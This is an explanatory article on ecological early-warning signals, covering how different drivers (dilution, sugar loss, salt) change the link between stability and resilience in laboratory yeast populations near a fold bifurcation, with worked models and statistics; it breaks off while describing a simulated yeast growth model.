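# How the choice of environmental driver changes early-warning signal performance

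## Tipping points, drivers and early-warning statistics

Early-warning signals are statistics that tend to change before a complex system, such as a fish stock, a lake or the climate, shifts abruptly from one state to another. The two most common are variance, which measures how widely a quantity fluctuates, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely each observation resembles the one before it. Ecologists began using these statistics because a system can look much the same until shortly before it collapses, and because models of real ecosystems are seldom accurate enough to predict where the threshold lies. The driver is whatever pushes the system towards that threshold, such as harvesting, drought or a shortage of food.

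Experimenters had long tested early-warning signals with one driver at a time, so it was unclear whether a signal that worked for one driver would work for another. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) pushed laboratory yeast populations towards collapse either by diluting the cultures more heavily each day or by cutting their sugar supply. Signals appeared before collapse in both cases, but for the same loss of resilience, the population's capacity to survive a large shock, they were weaker when sugar was the driver. The difference arises because the signals measure stability, the rate of recovery from small disturbances, which ecologists often conflate with resilience.

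### Equilibria, basins and folds

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if even a tiny disturbance sends the system further away. Some systems have two stable equilibria under the same external conditions, which ecologists call alternative stable states. Shallow lakes are a standard example, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. The water may be clear and full of rooted plants, or turbid and full of algae.

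A system with two stable states can be pictured as a ball in a landscape of two valleys separated by a ridge. The valley floors are stable equilibria, the top of the ridge is an unstable one, and a driver slowly reshapes the landscape. Meyer (2015) notes in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* that, unlike a real ball, this one has no momentum. Its speed at each point depends only on the slope there, so it slows as it nears the valley floor and does not overshoot. The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of all states from which the system returns to it. Where a single variable such as population density describes the system, an unstable equilibrium marks the edge of the basin.

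A model of a harvested population makes this concrete. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, use it as their illustration:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/K) − cX²/(X² + 1)

Here X is population density. The first term is growth, which slows as the population nears the carrying capacity K. The second is the harvest, which levels off at a maximum rate c when the population is large. With K = 10 and c = 2, the equation has stable equilibria at 7.32 and 0.68 and an unstable one at 2. A population at 7.32 that suddenly loses 5 units recovers. If it loses 6, it falls below the unstable equilibrium and declines to 0.68.

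When the harvest rate rises to 2.6, the upper stable equilibrium drops to 5 and the unstable one rises to 4.56, so a loss of half a unit is enough to make the population collapse. At a harvest rate of about 2.604, the two equilibria meet and vanish in a fold bifurcation. Beyond that rate, the low state is the only equilibrium above zero, and the population falls to it however slowly the harvest rate increases. Reducing the harvest slightly does not bring the fish back, because the low state persists until the rate drops below about 1.79. Ecologists call this lag hysteresis, and it is much of the reason people want early warnings.

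### Critical slowing down

Near the upper equilibrium of the harvesting model, a small disturbance decays at a rate of 0.47 per unit of time when c is 2 and 0.038 when c is 2.6. This slowing of recovery as the system approaches a bifurcation is called critical slowing down.

Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, explain without algebra why recovery slows near a threshold. On the safe side of the threshold, the equilibrium attracts nearby states. At the threshold it neither attracts nor repels them, so small disturbances do not decay. The recovery rate is therefore positive on the safe side and must shrink continuously to zero as the system approaches the threshold.

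The idea of using slowing recovery to forecast a threshold is older. Wissel (1981), in *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), showed that near such a threshold the inverse of the return time is proportional to the square root of the driver's distance from it. The square of the inverse return time, plotted against the driver, should therefore fall on a straight line. An experimenter could measure a few points at safe values of the driver and extend the line to zero to find the threshold without taking the system there. Wissel proposed trying this on rotifers, tiny aquatic animals that are easy to culture, by removing a fixed number of them each day. Van Nes and Scheffer credit a 1984 paper by Wissel with the general proof that recovery slows to zero.

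Deliberately disturbing a lake or fishery over and over is rarely practical. But weather, disease and chance constantly disturb every natural system, and slow recovery should be visible in the resulting fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues made the case for inferring recovery from these fluctuations, with examples ranging from ancient climate shifts to epileptic seizures, and their review shaped much of the current field.

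Slowing does not prove that a collapse is coming. Van Nes and Scheffer point out that it also precedes a change from a steady state to regular cycles, and a threshold at which the system only becomes more sensitive to its conditions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected cases of abrupt shifts without slowing and of slowing without an abrupt shift. A rising signal is therefore primarily evidence of slow recovery, which may or may not mean danger.

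### Stability and resilience

Stability, written λ, is the rate at which a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. In the landscape it is the curvature of the valley floor. Resilience, written r, is the largest sudden loss from which the system can still recover, which is the horizontal distance from the floor to the ridge. In the harvesting model with c at 2, λ is 0.47. The stable equilibrium is at 7.32 and the unstable one is at 2, so r is 5.32. Stability depends only on what happens close to the stable equilibrium, whereas resilience also depends on the position of the unstable equilibrium, which measurements near the valley floor cannot locate directly. A system can have high resilience but low stability, as in a wide valley with an almost flat floor, or low resilience but high stability, as in a narrow, steep one.

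These are Dai and colleagues' definitions, but many authors use "resilience" for both properties. Meyer traces the split to the ecologists Stuart Pimm, who defined resilience as the speed of return, and C. S. Holling, who called that "engineering resilience" and reserved "ecological resilience" for the capacity to stay within a basin. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, sort more than twenty published indicators under those two headings and observe that the local ones are not designed to find the largest disturbance a system can absorb. Scheffer and colleagues describe a system far from its threshold as resilient "in two respects", a large basin and a high recovery rate. This is accurate for their example, but it makes the two properties easy to confuse.

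*Return times and resilience*, an appendix published by the journal *Ecology and Society*, warns that anyone who takes stability against small disturbances to imply stability against large ones will conclude that precautions are never necessary. It also notes that a system can recover quickly from small shocks but slowly from a large one, if the large shock leaves it near the unstable equilibrium, where movement is slow. Slow returns after large and small disturbances may therefore have different causes.

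The best way to measure r depends on the expected shocks. Counting individuals lost suits shocks that remove a fixed number. If shocks remove a fixed proportion of the population, Dai and colleagues suggest using the ratio of the two equilibria. By that measure, the model population can survive a loss of about 73% when c is 2 but only about 9% when c is 2.6.

### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

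Suppose an observer counts a population once a day, and let x(t) be the gap between the count on day t and the stable equilibrium. Left alone, the gap shrinks by the same proportion every day, to e^(−λ) of its previous size. Write ρ for that proportion and add a random daily shock ε(t) with mean zero and variance σ²:

x(t+1) = ρx(t) + ε(t), where ρ = e^(−λ)

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). (Many texts use λ for a negative number, the eigenvalue of the equilibrium; here it is the positive recovery rate.)

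The variance follows in two steps. Each new shock is independent of the gap carried over from the day before, so their variances add, and multiplying a quantity by ρ multiplies its variance by ρ². Under steady conditions tomorrow's variance V equals today's, which gives V = ρ²V + σ², and therefore

V = σ²/(1 − ρ²)

As λ falls towards zero, ρ approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. Shocks pile up faster than they decay.

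The correlation between counts one day apart is ρ, and between counts k days apart it is ρ^k, or e^(−λk). It drops to 1/e, about 37%, after 1/λ days, which is the autocorrelation time. With real data, an analyst estimates ρ from successive observations and calculates the autocorrelation time as −1/ln ρ.

If a population's stability, λ, falls from 1.2 to 0.4 per day, ρ rises from 0.30 to 0.67. If a shock removed 100 individuals, 67 of them would still be missing a day later, instead of 30. The variance rises by 65%, from 1.10σ² to 1.82σ², but the standard deviation rises by only 28%. The autocorrelation time triples, from 0.83 to 2.5 days. If λ fell further, to 0.1, the variance would reach 5.5σ² and the autocorrelation time 10 days. Over this range, most of the growth in both comes after two-thirds of the original stability has been lost.

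Ecologists often report the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, which allows comparison between populations of different sizes. But the CV also depends on changes in the mean, and populations usually shrink as conditions worsen. If the mean fell by a quarter while λ went from 1.2 to 0.4, the CV would rise by 71%, compared with 28% if the mean stayed constant. The same fall in the mean would raise the CV by a third even if recovery had not slowed at all. The variance rises with σ² when the shocks themselves grow, whether or not recovery has slowed. Autocorrelation has neither problem in this simple model, but error in the counts lowers it, and a reliable estimate needs a lot of data.

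### Measuring a trend

A single high reading is weak evidence, so analysts look for a sustained rise. With one long record, they usually remove any underlying trend, calculate the statistic over a window of recent observations, and repeat the calculation as the window moves forward. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report guidelines of at least 30 to 50 observations per window. With many replicate populations, an experimenter can calculate the statistic across the replicates on each day.

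The usual score for the resulting series is Kendall's τ. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Five daily CVs of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.19 form ten pairs, nine rising and one falling, so τ is 0.8. A series that rises at every step scores +1, one that falls at every step scores −1, and one with no overall direction scores near zero.

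Because τ uses only the order of the values, a single outlier cannot dominate it, but it also does not measure the size of a change. If the CV rises at every step, τ is +1 whether the CV goes from 0.10 to 0.11 or increases tenfold. A higher τ under one driver than under another therefore indicates a more consistent rise, not necessarily a larger one. Significance tests also need care, because overlapping windows share most of their data and can make a trend look more certain than it is.

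### The assumption behind the warning

Variance and autocorrelation depend on λ, but a fishery manager mostly wants to know r, which measures how bad a year the stock can take. People who use λ to judge r are assuming that the two are linked, and they do so fairly openly. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience indicators*, treat slow recovery near a tipping point as a sign of low resilience, meaning that it would take little to push the ecosystem into a contrasting state.

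There are decent grounds for using recovery speed as a guide to the size of the basin. In the harvesting model, raising c from 2 to 2.6 cuts both the recovery rate λ and the basin size r to about a twelfth of their former values. Scheffer and colleagues give a simpler case, dx/dt = s(x − a)(x − b), where a is the stable equilibrium, b is the unstable one and s is a positive scaling factor. The distance from the stable equilibrium to the edge of the basin is b − a, and the recovery rate is s(b − a), exactly proportional to that distance. They add that in more realistic models the relation is still monotonic and often nearly linear.

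But the proportionality in that equation holds only while s stays fixed, just as the harvesting example changes c and keeps K fixed. A driver that lowered s would slow recovery and raise the warning statistics without changing the basin's width. A driver that moved a towards b while raising s could shrink the basin without slowing recovery. Very close to a fold, λ and r must decline together, but a useful warning has to come earlier, while the system is still resilient enough to survive a bad year.

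## Yeast populations collapsed by dilution and by sugar loss

To test whether stability and resilience fall together, an experimenter must be able to measure both and to cause the same collapse in more than one way. Dai and colleagues grew budding yeast, the species used in baking and brewing, on sucrose (table sugar). Yeast multiplies fast enough for a population to collapse within three weeks, and a single plastic plate can hold 96 separate populations.

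### Why sparse yeast die out

Yeast cells cannot use sucrose directly, so they secrete an enzyme that splits it into glucose and fructose in the space between the cell membrane and the cell wall. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, explain that about 99% of these sugars diffuse away before the cell that made them can absorb them, so each cell lives mostly on sugar released by its neighbours. A dense culture has plenty of this sugar, but in a sparse culture it is too dilute to be of much use, and the cells grow slowly on the 1% that they keep.

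Slow-growing populations died out because they were diluted every day. The researchers grew each population in 0.2 millilitres of liquid, shaken at 30°C, for 23 hours. They then measured its density from how much light the culture blocked, moved a small fraction into fresh medium and discarded the rest. A dilution factor of 500 means that one part in 500 moved on, so the population had to grow 500-fold, or double about nine times, before the next transfer to maintain its numbers. A population that falls short starts the next day sparser, has less shared sugar, grows even more slowly and soon disappears. The density at which growth offsets dilution is the unstable equilibrium, which is the minimum viable density for that dilution factor. Ecologists say that a population that shrinks when it is too sparse has a strong Allee effect.

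The comparison of drivers built on an earlier study that used dilution alone. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) found that each cell's growth rate was about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones. Growth compounds, so cells that would multiply 500-fold in a day at one rate would multiply about 6,000-fold at a rate 40% higher, if the food lasted. A dense culture can therefore withstand a wide range of dilution factors that a sparse one cannot.

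The 2012 team mapped that range by starting cultures at many different densities under eight dilution factors. At a dilution factor of 250, populations always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, the outcome depended on the starting density, and at higher factors every population died out. The team also tested resilience directly by adding salt to the medium for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones went extinct.

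The early-warning signals rose as the populations approached the fold, as theory predicts. Across at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor, followed for five days, the coefficient of variation (CV) more than quadrupled and the autocorrelation time rose from less than two days to more than a week. The standard deviation only a little more than doubled, so a falling mean accounted for much of the rise in the CV. The CV began to climb at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well before the fold, while the autocorrelation time did not rise markedly until about 1,200.

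Another laboratory has since reproduced the collapse. Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found that their yeast survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. A growth model fitted to their data put the fold at about 1,505. Using much the same method that Wissel had proposed for rotifers, they measured recovery only at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, extended the trend to the point where recovery would stop, and forecast a collapse at 1,582. The fold is therefore real, but the dilution factor at which it occurs is uncertain by about 100.

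### Two slow ramps

For the 2015 comparison, Dai and colleagues ran two experiments in which they made conditions a little worse every day. In the dilution experiment, which imitated a rising death rate, sucrose stayed at 2% while the dilution factor, after four days at 500, rose by 10% a day, eventually exceeding 2,500. In the sugar experiment, which imitated a failing food supply, the dilution factor stayed at 500 while the sucrose concentration, after three days at 5%, fell by 20% a day until it reached 0.05%. Each experiment had a control group that stayed at the starting conditions.

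A population on a ramp never settles, so the researchers needed a rule for dating its collapse. They divided each day's density by the previous day's. This ratio stayed close to 1 in the controls but was somewhat below 1 on the ramps, because those populations were following a falling equilibrium. The ratio dropped steeply once the equilibrium had vanished, and the researchers defined the tipping point as the day it fell below 0.5.

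Each worsening environment had 36 replicate populations. Dai and colleagues excluded those on the plate edges and calculated the statistics from the remaining 20. They took the CV across these populations each day, and estimated the autocorrelation time by correlating the populations' densities on one day with their densities on the next.

| | Rising dilution | Falling sucrose |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | Sucrose at 2% | Dilution factor at 500 |
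| Starting level | Dilution factor 500 | Sucrose 5% |
| Daily change | Up 10% | Down 20% |
| Estimated tipping point | Day 16, at 1,569 | Day 20, at 0.11% |
| Trend in CV (Kendall's τ) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Trend in autocorrelation time (τ) | 0.27, not significant | 0.09, not significant |

The CV gave a clear warning under both drivers. Under each, the chance of so strong a trend arising at random was less than one in 4,000, and the control groups showed no trend. A τ of 0.71 means that the later day had the higher CV in about 86% of pairs of days, and a τ of 0.59 means about 80%. This gap is small, and Dai and colleagues report a P value for each trend but not for the difference between them, so the τ values alone are weak evidence that the drivers differ.

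The autocorrelation results are weaker still, because twenty populations are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the true correlation between successive days were 0.5, a typical day's estimate might be 0.33 or 0.67, which correspond to autocorrelation times of 0.9 and 2.5 days. Scatter of that size can easily hide a real trend over two or three weeks.

Both statistics are also harder to interpret during a ramp. All the populations were approaching each day's new equilibrium from above, so the spread among them reflected that descent as well as random disturbances around an equilibrium.

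### A common scale for different drivers

Even a large difference in signal performance between the two ramps would have been hard to interpret. Dilution and sucrose are measured in different units, and there is no reason to expect a 10% rise in dilution and a 20% cut in sucrose to push a population towards collapse at the same rate. That rate affects the signals, because a sufficiently abrupt change will destroy a population before any signal has time to develop.

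The ramps also started at different sucrose concentrations, 2% in the dilution experiment and 5% in the sugar experiment, which came down to about 2% only on day 7. From that shared condition, the dilution ramp took 12 days to reach its tipping point and the sugar ramp took 13, so a large mismatch in speed is less likely. But the sugar record also included several earlier days when sucrose was more plentiful. If the CV changed little on those days, they would have lowered τ for reasons unrelated to how yeast respond to hunger.

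Dai and colleagues therefore switched to fixed environments. They held each population under constant conditions, let it settle, and measured its fluctuations over five days. A series of such environments, each harsher than the last, is equivalent to an infinitely slow ramp.

The dilution series used factors of 500, 750, 1,000, 1,133, 1,266, 1,400 and 1,600, all with 2% sucrose. Its fold diagram and CVs came from the 2012 study, which had 46 or more replicates at each level. The sugar series kept the dilution factor at 500 and used nine sucrose concentrations from 2% down to 0.16%, spaced more closely towards the low end. It included 327 analysed populations, with 53 at the highest concentration and 21 at the lowest. The two series share one environment, a dilution factor of 500 with 2% sucrose, as their starting point. Populations collapsed at a dilution factor of about 1,600 in the first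 series and at about 0.12% sucrose in the second, both close to the levels at which the ramped populations had tipped.

Holding each environment fixed removes differences in how fast the drivers change, but the distances to the fold are still in different units and cannot be compared. A population at a dilution factor of 1,400 is 200 short of its fold, while one at 0.2% sucrose is 0.08 percentage points from its own. If the sugar series showed weaker signals, that could be because it stopped further from its fold, and one more reduction in sucrose might have made the signals as strong as in the dilution series.

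The solution was to measure distance to the fold by resilience, r, instead of in units of the driver. Resilience is measured in yeast cells per microlitre for both drivers, and it falls to zero at the fold in both series. This makes it possible to compare the fluctuations of two populations that have each lost half their resilience, one through dilution and the other through reduced sugar. The exact position of the fold also matters less, because r is calculated from population densities rather than from the gap between the current driver value and an estimated threshold.

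Dai and colleagues plotted the CV against r and found that, for the same loss of resilience, it rose more under dilution than under sugar loss. The autocorrelation time also rose more under dilution, and these estimates used far more data than the ramps had provided. The autocorrelation time, unlike the CV, does not depend on mean density, so a difference in mean density between starved and diluted populations cannot explain why both statistics rose more under dilution.

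They also used the fixed-environment measurements to estimate how much resilience the populations in the ramps had left on each of the last ten days before tipping. For a given loss of r, the CV had again risen more under dilution than under sugar loss. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate this difference from the effect of the ramps' speeds, so the evidence comes mainly from the fixed environments.

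### Reading r and λ from one day's growth

To explain the gap, Dai and colleagues needed λ as well as r, preferably with λ measured independently of the fluctuations they were trying to explain. They obtained both from a single curve, n(t+1) = f(n(t)), which relates a population's density on day t, n(t), to its density on the next day.

The curve can be drawn on a graph of tomorrow's density against today's, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. A very sparse population shrinks, so the curve starts below the diagonal. At intermediate densities the population grows, and the curve is above the diagonal. At high densities food runs short, and the curve drops below the diagonal again. The curve therefore crosses the diagonal twice above zero, at the unstable equilibrium and then, at a higher density, at the stable one.

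The measurement then went as follows:

1. Start cultures at a wide range of densities and record each one daily for about a week. Every pair of successive days gives one point on the curve.
2. Find the stable equilibrium by averaging the density of replicates that have settled, over five days.
3. Find the unstable equilibrium by fitting the points at low density and locating where tomorrow's density equals today's. The fit uses only points above about 500 cells per microlitre, below which the density readings become inaccurate, and below the density at which growth is fastest.
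4. Subtract the unstable density from the stable one. The result is r.
5. Fit the slope of the curve at the stable equilibrium, using points between half and one and a half times the stable density, and convert the slope into λ.

For a dilution factor of 1,400, Ghadami and colleagues forecast a stable equilibrium of 57,500 cells per microlitre and an unstable one of 24,800. The difference between them, r, would be 32,700, so a population at the stable equilibrium could lose up to 57% of its cells and still recover.

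The last step works because any smooth curve looks straight if one examines a short enough piece of it. Close to the stable equilibrium, tomorrow's gap from equilibrium is simply today's gap multiplied by the slope. The slope is therefore the daily proportion e^(−λ), which gives

λ = −ln f′(n*)

where n* is the stable density and f′(n*) is the slope of the curve there.

Suppose the stable density is 60,000 and a population starting at 50,000 reaches 57,000 the next day. Its distance from the stable density has shrunk from 10,000 to 3,000, so the slope is 0.3 and λ is 1.2 per day. If the population had reached only 53,300, the slope would be 0.67 and λ would be 0.4 per day.

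The same graph shows why both quantities reach zero together at the fold. As conditions worsen, the middle of the curve sinks towards the diagonal and the two crossings move closer together. At the fold, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so r is zero. Because the curve is smooth, it must have the same slope as the diagonal at that point, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so λ is zero too.

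Measuring λ this way makes the explanation less circular. The CV and the autocorrelation time are calculated from fluctuations in settled populations, whereas λ is estimated from how populations at a range of densities grow in a day. If the researchers had inferred λ from the autocorrelation time, the two would have agreed by construction.

The method estimates λ less accurately near the fold. It fits a straight line to points from half to one and a half times the stable density, which is a wide range for measuring small disturbances. In the forecast for a dilution factor of 1,400, the unstable equilibrium is at 43% of the stable density, just outside that range. Nearer the fold it falls inside the range, and the fitted line then mixes the slope at the stable equilibrium with the steeper part of the curve around the unstable one. The estimates of λ are most trustworthy at moderate stress,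 when a warning would also be most useful.

### Two paths to collapse, with salt between them

Each environment can be plotted as a point on a graph of stability against resilience. As a driver worsens, the points trace a curve called the stability–resilience path for that driver. The dilution and sugar paths both start at the environment with a dilution factor of 500 and 2% sucrose, and both must end at the origin, where λ and r are zero. The definition of a fold does not require them to follow the same route in between.

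Yeast populations lost stability more quickly under rising dilution than under sugar loss, so at any given resilience they recovered more slowly from small disturbances. This matches the pattern in the CV and the autocorrelation time. Populations losing sugar still recovered fairly quickly from small disturbances, even though they had become less able to survive a large one. This is probably because sugar affects both how dense a population can become and how fast sparse cells grow, whereas dilution affects only how many cells survive each transfer.

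As a check, Dai and colleagues tested a third driver by growing yeast at six steady concentrations of ordinary salt, from none to 300 millimoles (about 18 grams) per litre, with the dilution factor at 500 and sucrose at 2%. The constant salt pushed the population towards its own fold, whereas the one-day salt shock in 2012 tested whether a population could survive. The highest concentration was well below the lethal level, and the experiment took less than a week, so the researchers expected the yeast to adapt very little.

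The salt path ran between the other two, and the rise in the CV for a given loss of resilience was also intermediate under salt, as expected if the path determines the strength of the warning. This confirmation is modest because three drivers can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. Theory strengthens the evidence, since it already links a smaller λ to larger and longer-lasting fluctuations.

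All three drivers lowered stability and resilience together, so a rising CV would have given some warning under any of them. But if a manager had calibrated a threshold under dilution, such as "act when the CV has doubled", the CV would have reached it later under sugar loss, when less resilience remained.

### How far the yeast results carry

The experiments used one strain of one species, and adding a second strain changed which indicators gave a clear warning. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, added yeast that lacked the gene for splitting sucrose and lived on the sugar that other cells released. As dilution increased, the number of enzyme-producing cells rose and was highest close to the collapse. The CV still gave a warning for both strains. Return time and autocorrelation did not increase significantly when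 calculated for each strain separately, although the samples were fairly small. The slowing was clear only when the researchers analysed the changes in both strains' numbers together.

In a similar mixture, Sanchez and Gore found that total density was about 3% lower than in a pure culture of producers, while resilience was about five times lower. When they diluted cultures 32,000-fold for one day instead of the usual 667-fold, all six pure populations survived and all six mixed ones died, so population size did not indicate the risk of collapse. These two studies do not contradict the ranking of dilution, salt and sugar, but they suggest the ranking could differ in a community where species feed on or compete with one another.

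Isolation also matters, because natural populations usually exchange migrants and yeast in separate wells do not. Dai (2014), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse*, found that indicators based on fluctuations rose less in connected yeast populations than in isolated ones, because movement between neighbours evens out local differences. Limdi, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2018), in *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation*, linked nine populations to a central tenth. At a dilution factor of 1,300, none of their three networks survived, while all four sets of isolated populations did. At a dilution factor of 750, all three networks recovered from a day of heavy salt that wiped out four of five isolated sets. Linking made the yeast worse at enduring lasting stress but better at surviving a brief shock, so a network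 can be closer to its tipping point than an isolated population and still be more resilient.

The choice of wells is a smaller worry. Dai and colleagues excluded populations they suspected of reflecting pipetting mistakes or other differences in treatment. When they put all the wells back, the trends were similar and the increases were larger, so the exclusions did not create the warnings, but they might have affected the comparison between drivers. In the sugar series, the researchers dropped any well whose density jumped by more than 20,000 cells per microlitre from one day to the next, because they thought such jumps were probably errors. Real fluctuations also grow near a fold, so this filter may have discarded some of them. If it removed more real variation from the sugar data than the researchers' selection removed from the dilution data, it would have exaggerated the gap between the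 drivers.

The need for replicates is the bigger obstacle to using these indicators in the field. A laboratory can compare 20 or 50 copies of the same population on the same day, but a fishery manager has one stock and has to compare it with its own past. In a commentary on the 2012 experiment, the physicist Mehran Kardar (2013) valued microbial populations as a testing ground because replicates show how much an indicator varies between runs, but noted that these experiments leave out the fluctuating environments and many interacting species found in nature.

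The replicates contributed a lot because the ramps were short. The yeast populations reached their tipping points in 16 and 20 days, with one observation a day, whereas the usual advice for a single record is to have at least 30 to 50 observations in each window. Someone following one population would have seen it collapse before filling the first window. For much the same reason, Dai and colleagues did not try to analyse the populations individually.

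The ratio that Dai and colleagues suggest for proportional losses might suit yeast better than r, which is a difference between two densities. For example, a population with equilibria at 60,000 and 30,000 cells per microlitre has the same r as one with equilibria at 40,000 and 10,000, but the first can lose only half its cells before collapsing, while the second can lose three-quarters. Cutting the sugar limits how dense a population can become, so sugar-limited and diluted populations with the same r may well differ in this way. Dai and colleagues drew their paths using the difference, but yeast populations can also suffer proportional losses. A day of extra dilution, the shock that Sanchez and Gore used, removes the same fraction of a population whatever its size. The gap between the drivers could be wider or narrower when measured by the ratio.

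The ranking does hold on one other scale, the risk that a run of small disturbances, rather than a single large one, kills the population. When random disturbances are weak, this risk depends on the height of the ridge between the two valleys, which is roughly proportional to λr². At any given r, λ is lower under dilution than under sugar loss, so a diluted population needs a larger r to have the same λr², and its λ must then be smaller. At equal risk, a diluted population therefore recovers more slowly than one losing sugar and gives the stronger warning.

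## Why drivers differ in how much warning they give

Close to a fold, λ and r fall in a fixed proportion that depends on the driver. Further from the fold, that proportion can change.

### The square-root rule

On a plot of a population's growth rate, dx/dt, against its density, the curve forms an arch above zero between the unstable and the stable equilibrium. A worsening driver lowers the arch until, at the fold, its top only just touches zero. Any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its top, so at close range every fold has the same equation:

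dx/dt = μ − ax²

Here x is density measured from the point where the two equilibria will meet, μ is the height of the arch (the distance left to the fold), and a measures how sharply the arch bends. Growth is zero at x = √(μ/a), the stable equilibrium, and at x = −√(μ/a), the unstable one. The curve's slope at the stable equilibrium is −2√(aμ). Therefore

r = 2√(μ/a) and λ = 2√(aμ)

If the driver changes μ but not a, both quantities shrink as the square root of the remaining distance, so cutting that distance to a quarter halves them. Dai and colleagues reach the same result by combining the parabolic shape of a fold with Wissel's square-root law for return times.

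The square-root rule can hold far from the fold. In the harvesting model, raising the harvest rate from 2 to 2.6 reduces the distance to the fold from 0.604 to 0.004. The rule predicts that λ and r should fall to 8.5% of their former values, and they fall to 8.1% and 8.2%.

The same rule explains why variance rises so late. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) add continuous random noise of strength σ to this equation, which gives a variance of σ²/2λ. Halving the distance to the fold raises the variance by only 41%. The variance doubles once the driver has covered three-quarters of the remaining distance.

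Dividing one formula by the other gives λ = ar, the same proportionality as in Scheffer and colleagues' simpler equation, with a in place of the scaling factor s. A fold does not determine the value of a, so two drivers can bring the same population to a fold with different values of a. Farther from the fold, a driver can also alter a as it changes, which makes the path curve.

In the harvesting model, the choice of driver makes a small difference. Raising the harvest rate to 2.45 halves r and lowers λ from 0.47 to 0.24. Cutting the carrying capacity from 10 to 8.2 also halves r but lowers λ only to 0.27.

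### A basin that shrinks without slowing recovery

Dai and colleagues use a toy model to show how far apart two drivers can be. Its landscape is

V(x) = αx³ − βx²

with α and β both positive. The population moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, so dx/dt = 2βx − 3αx². There is an unstable equilibrium at zero and a stable one at 2β/3α, which gives

r = 2β/3α and λ = 2β

Resilience depends on both parameters, whereas stability depends only on β. With α = 1 and β = 3, r is 2 and λ is 6. There are two simple ways to halve r:

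| | Start | Halve β | Double α |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, β | 1, 3 | 1, 1.5 | 2, 3 |
| Resilience, r | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stability, λ | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Variance, relative to start | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Height of the ridge | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Halving β flattens the valley, which doubles both the variance and the autocorrelation time of the fluctuations. Doubling α brings the ridge closer but does not change the curvature of the valley floor. Monitoring the fluctuations would therefore show no change, even though the population could now survive only half the loss it could before.

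The model is the parabola again, with a = 3α and μ = β²/(3α). Doubling α halves μ, which on its own would slow recovery, but it also doubles a, so λ stays the same. If a driver raised a by more than enough to offset the fall in μ, recovery would speed up as the basin shrank.

The toy model ends in a transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold: as β passes through zero, the two equilibria meet and swap stability instead of vanishing. This happens because β is squared in the formula for μ, so the arch can sink to zero but never below it. Stability then falls in direct proportion to β rather than as a square root. Raising α alone never reaches the bifurcation, however small the basin becomes. In the version that Dai and colleagues describe, α rises first and β falls afterwards, so recovery eventually slows, but only after much of the resilience has been lost.

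### The height of the ridge

The height of the ridge, which governs the risk from a run of small disturbances, has an exact formula here. In both the toy model and the fold equation,

height = λr²/6

Near a fold, if *a* is held constant, λ and r each shrink as the square root of the remaining distance, so the height of the ridge shrinks as that distance to the power 3/2. When the distance falls to a quarter, the recovery rate halves and the ridge drops to an eighth of its height. In *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) derive both exponents for a system with two stable states and conclude that loss of recovery and risk of escape are separate quantities that must be measured separately.

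The height matters so much because it appears in an exponent. When noise is weak, the average wait before a population crosses the ridge is approximately

(2π/λ) × e^(2 × height/σ²)

This is the Eyring–Kramers law, simplified for a landscape whose valley and ridge are equally curved. With σ = 0.5, the toy population at its starting point would last about 80 trillion time units. Halving β would reduce that to about 114 time units, and doubling α would reduce it to about 3,100.

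The driver that gave no warning also left the population safer from small shocks, even though r was the same in both cases. But the signals also fail to warn when the same driver puts the population in danger. Raising α further, to 2.83, lowers the ridge to 0.5, the height it had after β was halved. The expected survival time falls from trillions of time units to about 57, while λ is still 6 and the variance and autocorrelation do not change.

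Noise also limits how much slowing anyone can observe. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen point out that the wait for a random collapse shortens as the threshold approaches, and an analyst needs time to calculate the statistics before it happens. Chekroun and Lucarini find that the ridge stops being a meaningful barrier once the remaining distance is about σ^(4/3). In their example, dx/dt = ε + x − x³, the driver is ε and the fold is at about 0.385. With σ = 0.1, the barrier fails about 0.05 short of the fold, where the recovery rate λ is still about 0.6, compared with 2 when ε is zero. A noisy system therefore seldom gets close enough to the fold for its recovery rate to fall to zero, as the textbook account describes.

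### A day of yeast growth

The toy model's parameters do not correspond to anything an experimenter can turn up or down. For that, Dai and colleagues simulated a simple model of a day in a yeast culture. After each transfer the cells do nothing for a lag of 2.97 hours, which leaves 20.03 hours of growth. The density N then changes at one of two rates:

dN/dt = γ_low N, while N is below N_c

dN/dt = γ_high N(1 − N/K), once N reaches N_c

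Sparse cells grow at γ_low = 0.3 per hour. When the density reaches N_c = 276 cells per microlitre, there is enough shared sugar for them to grow at γ_high = 0.4 per hour, slowing as they approach the carrying capacity K of 176,000. The dilution factor starts at 600.

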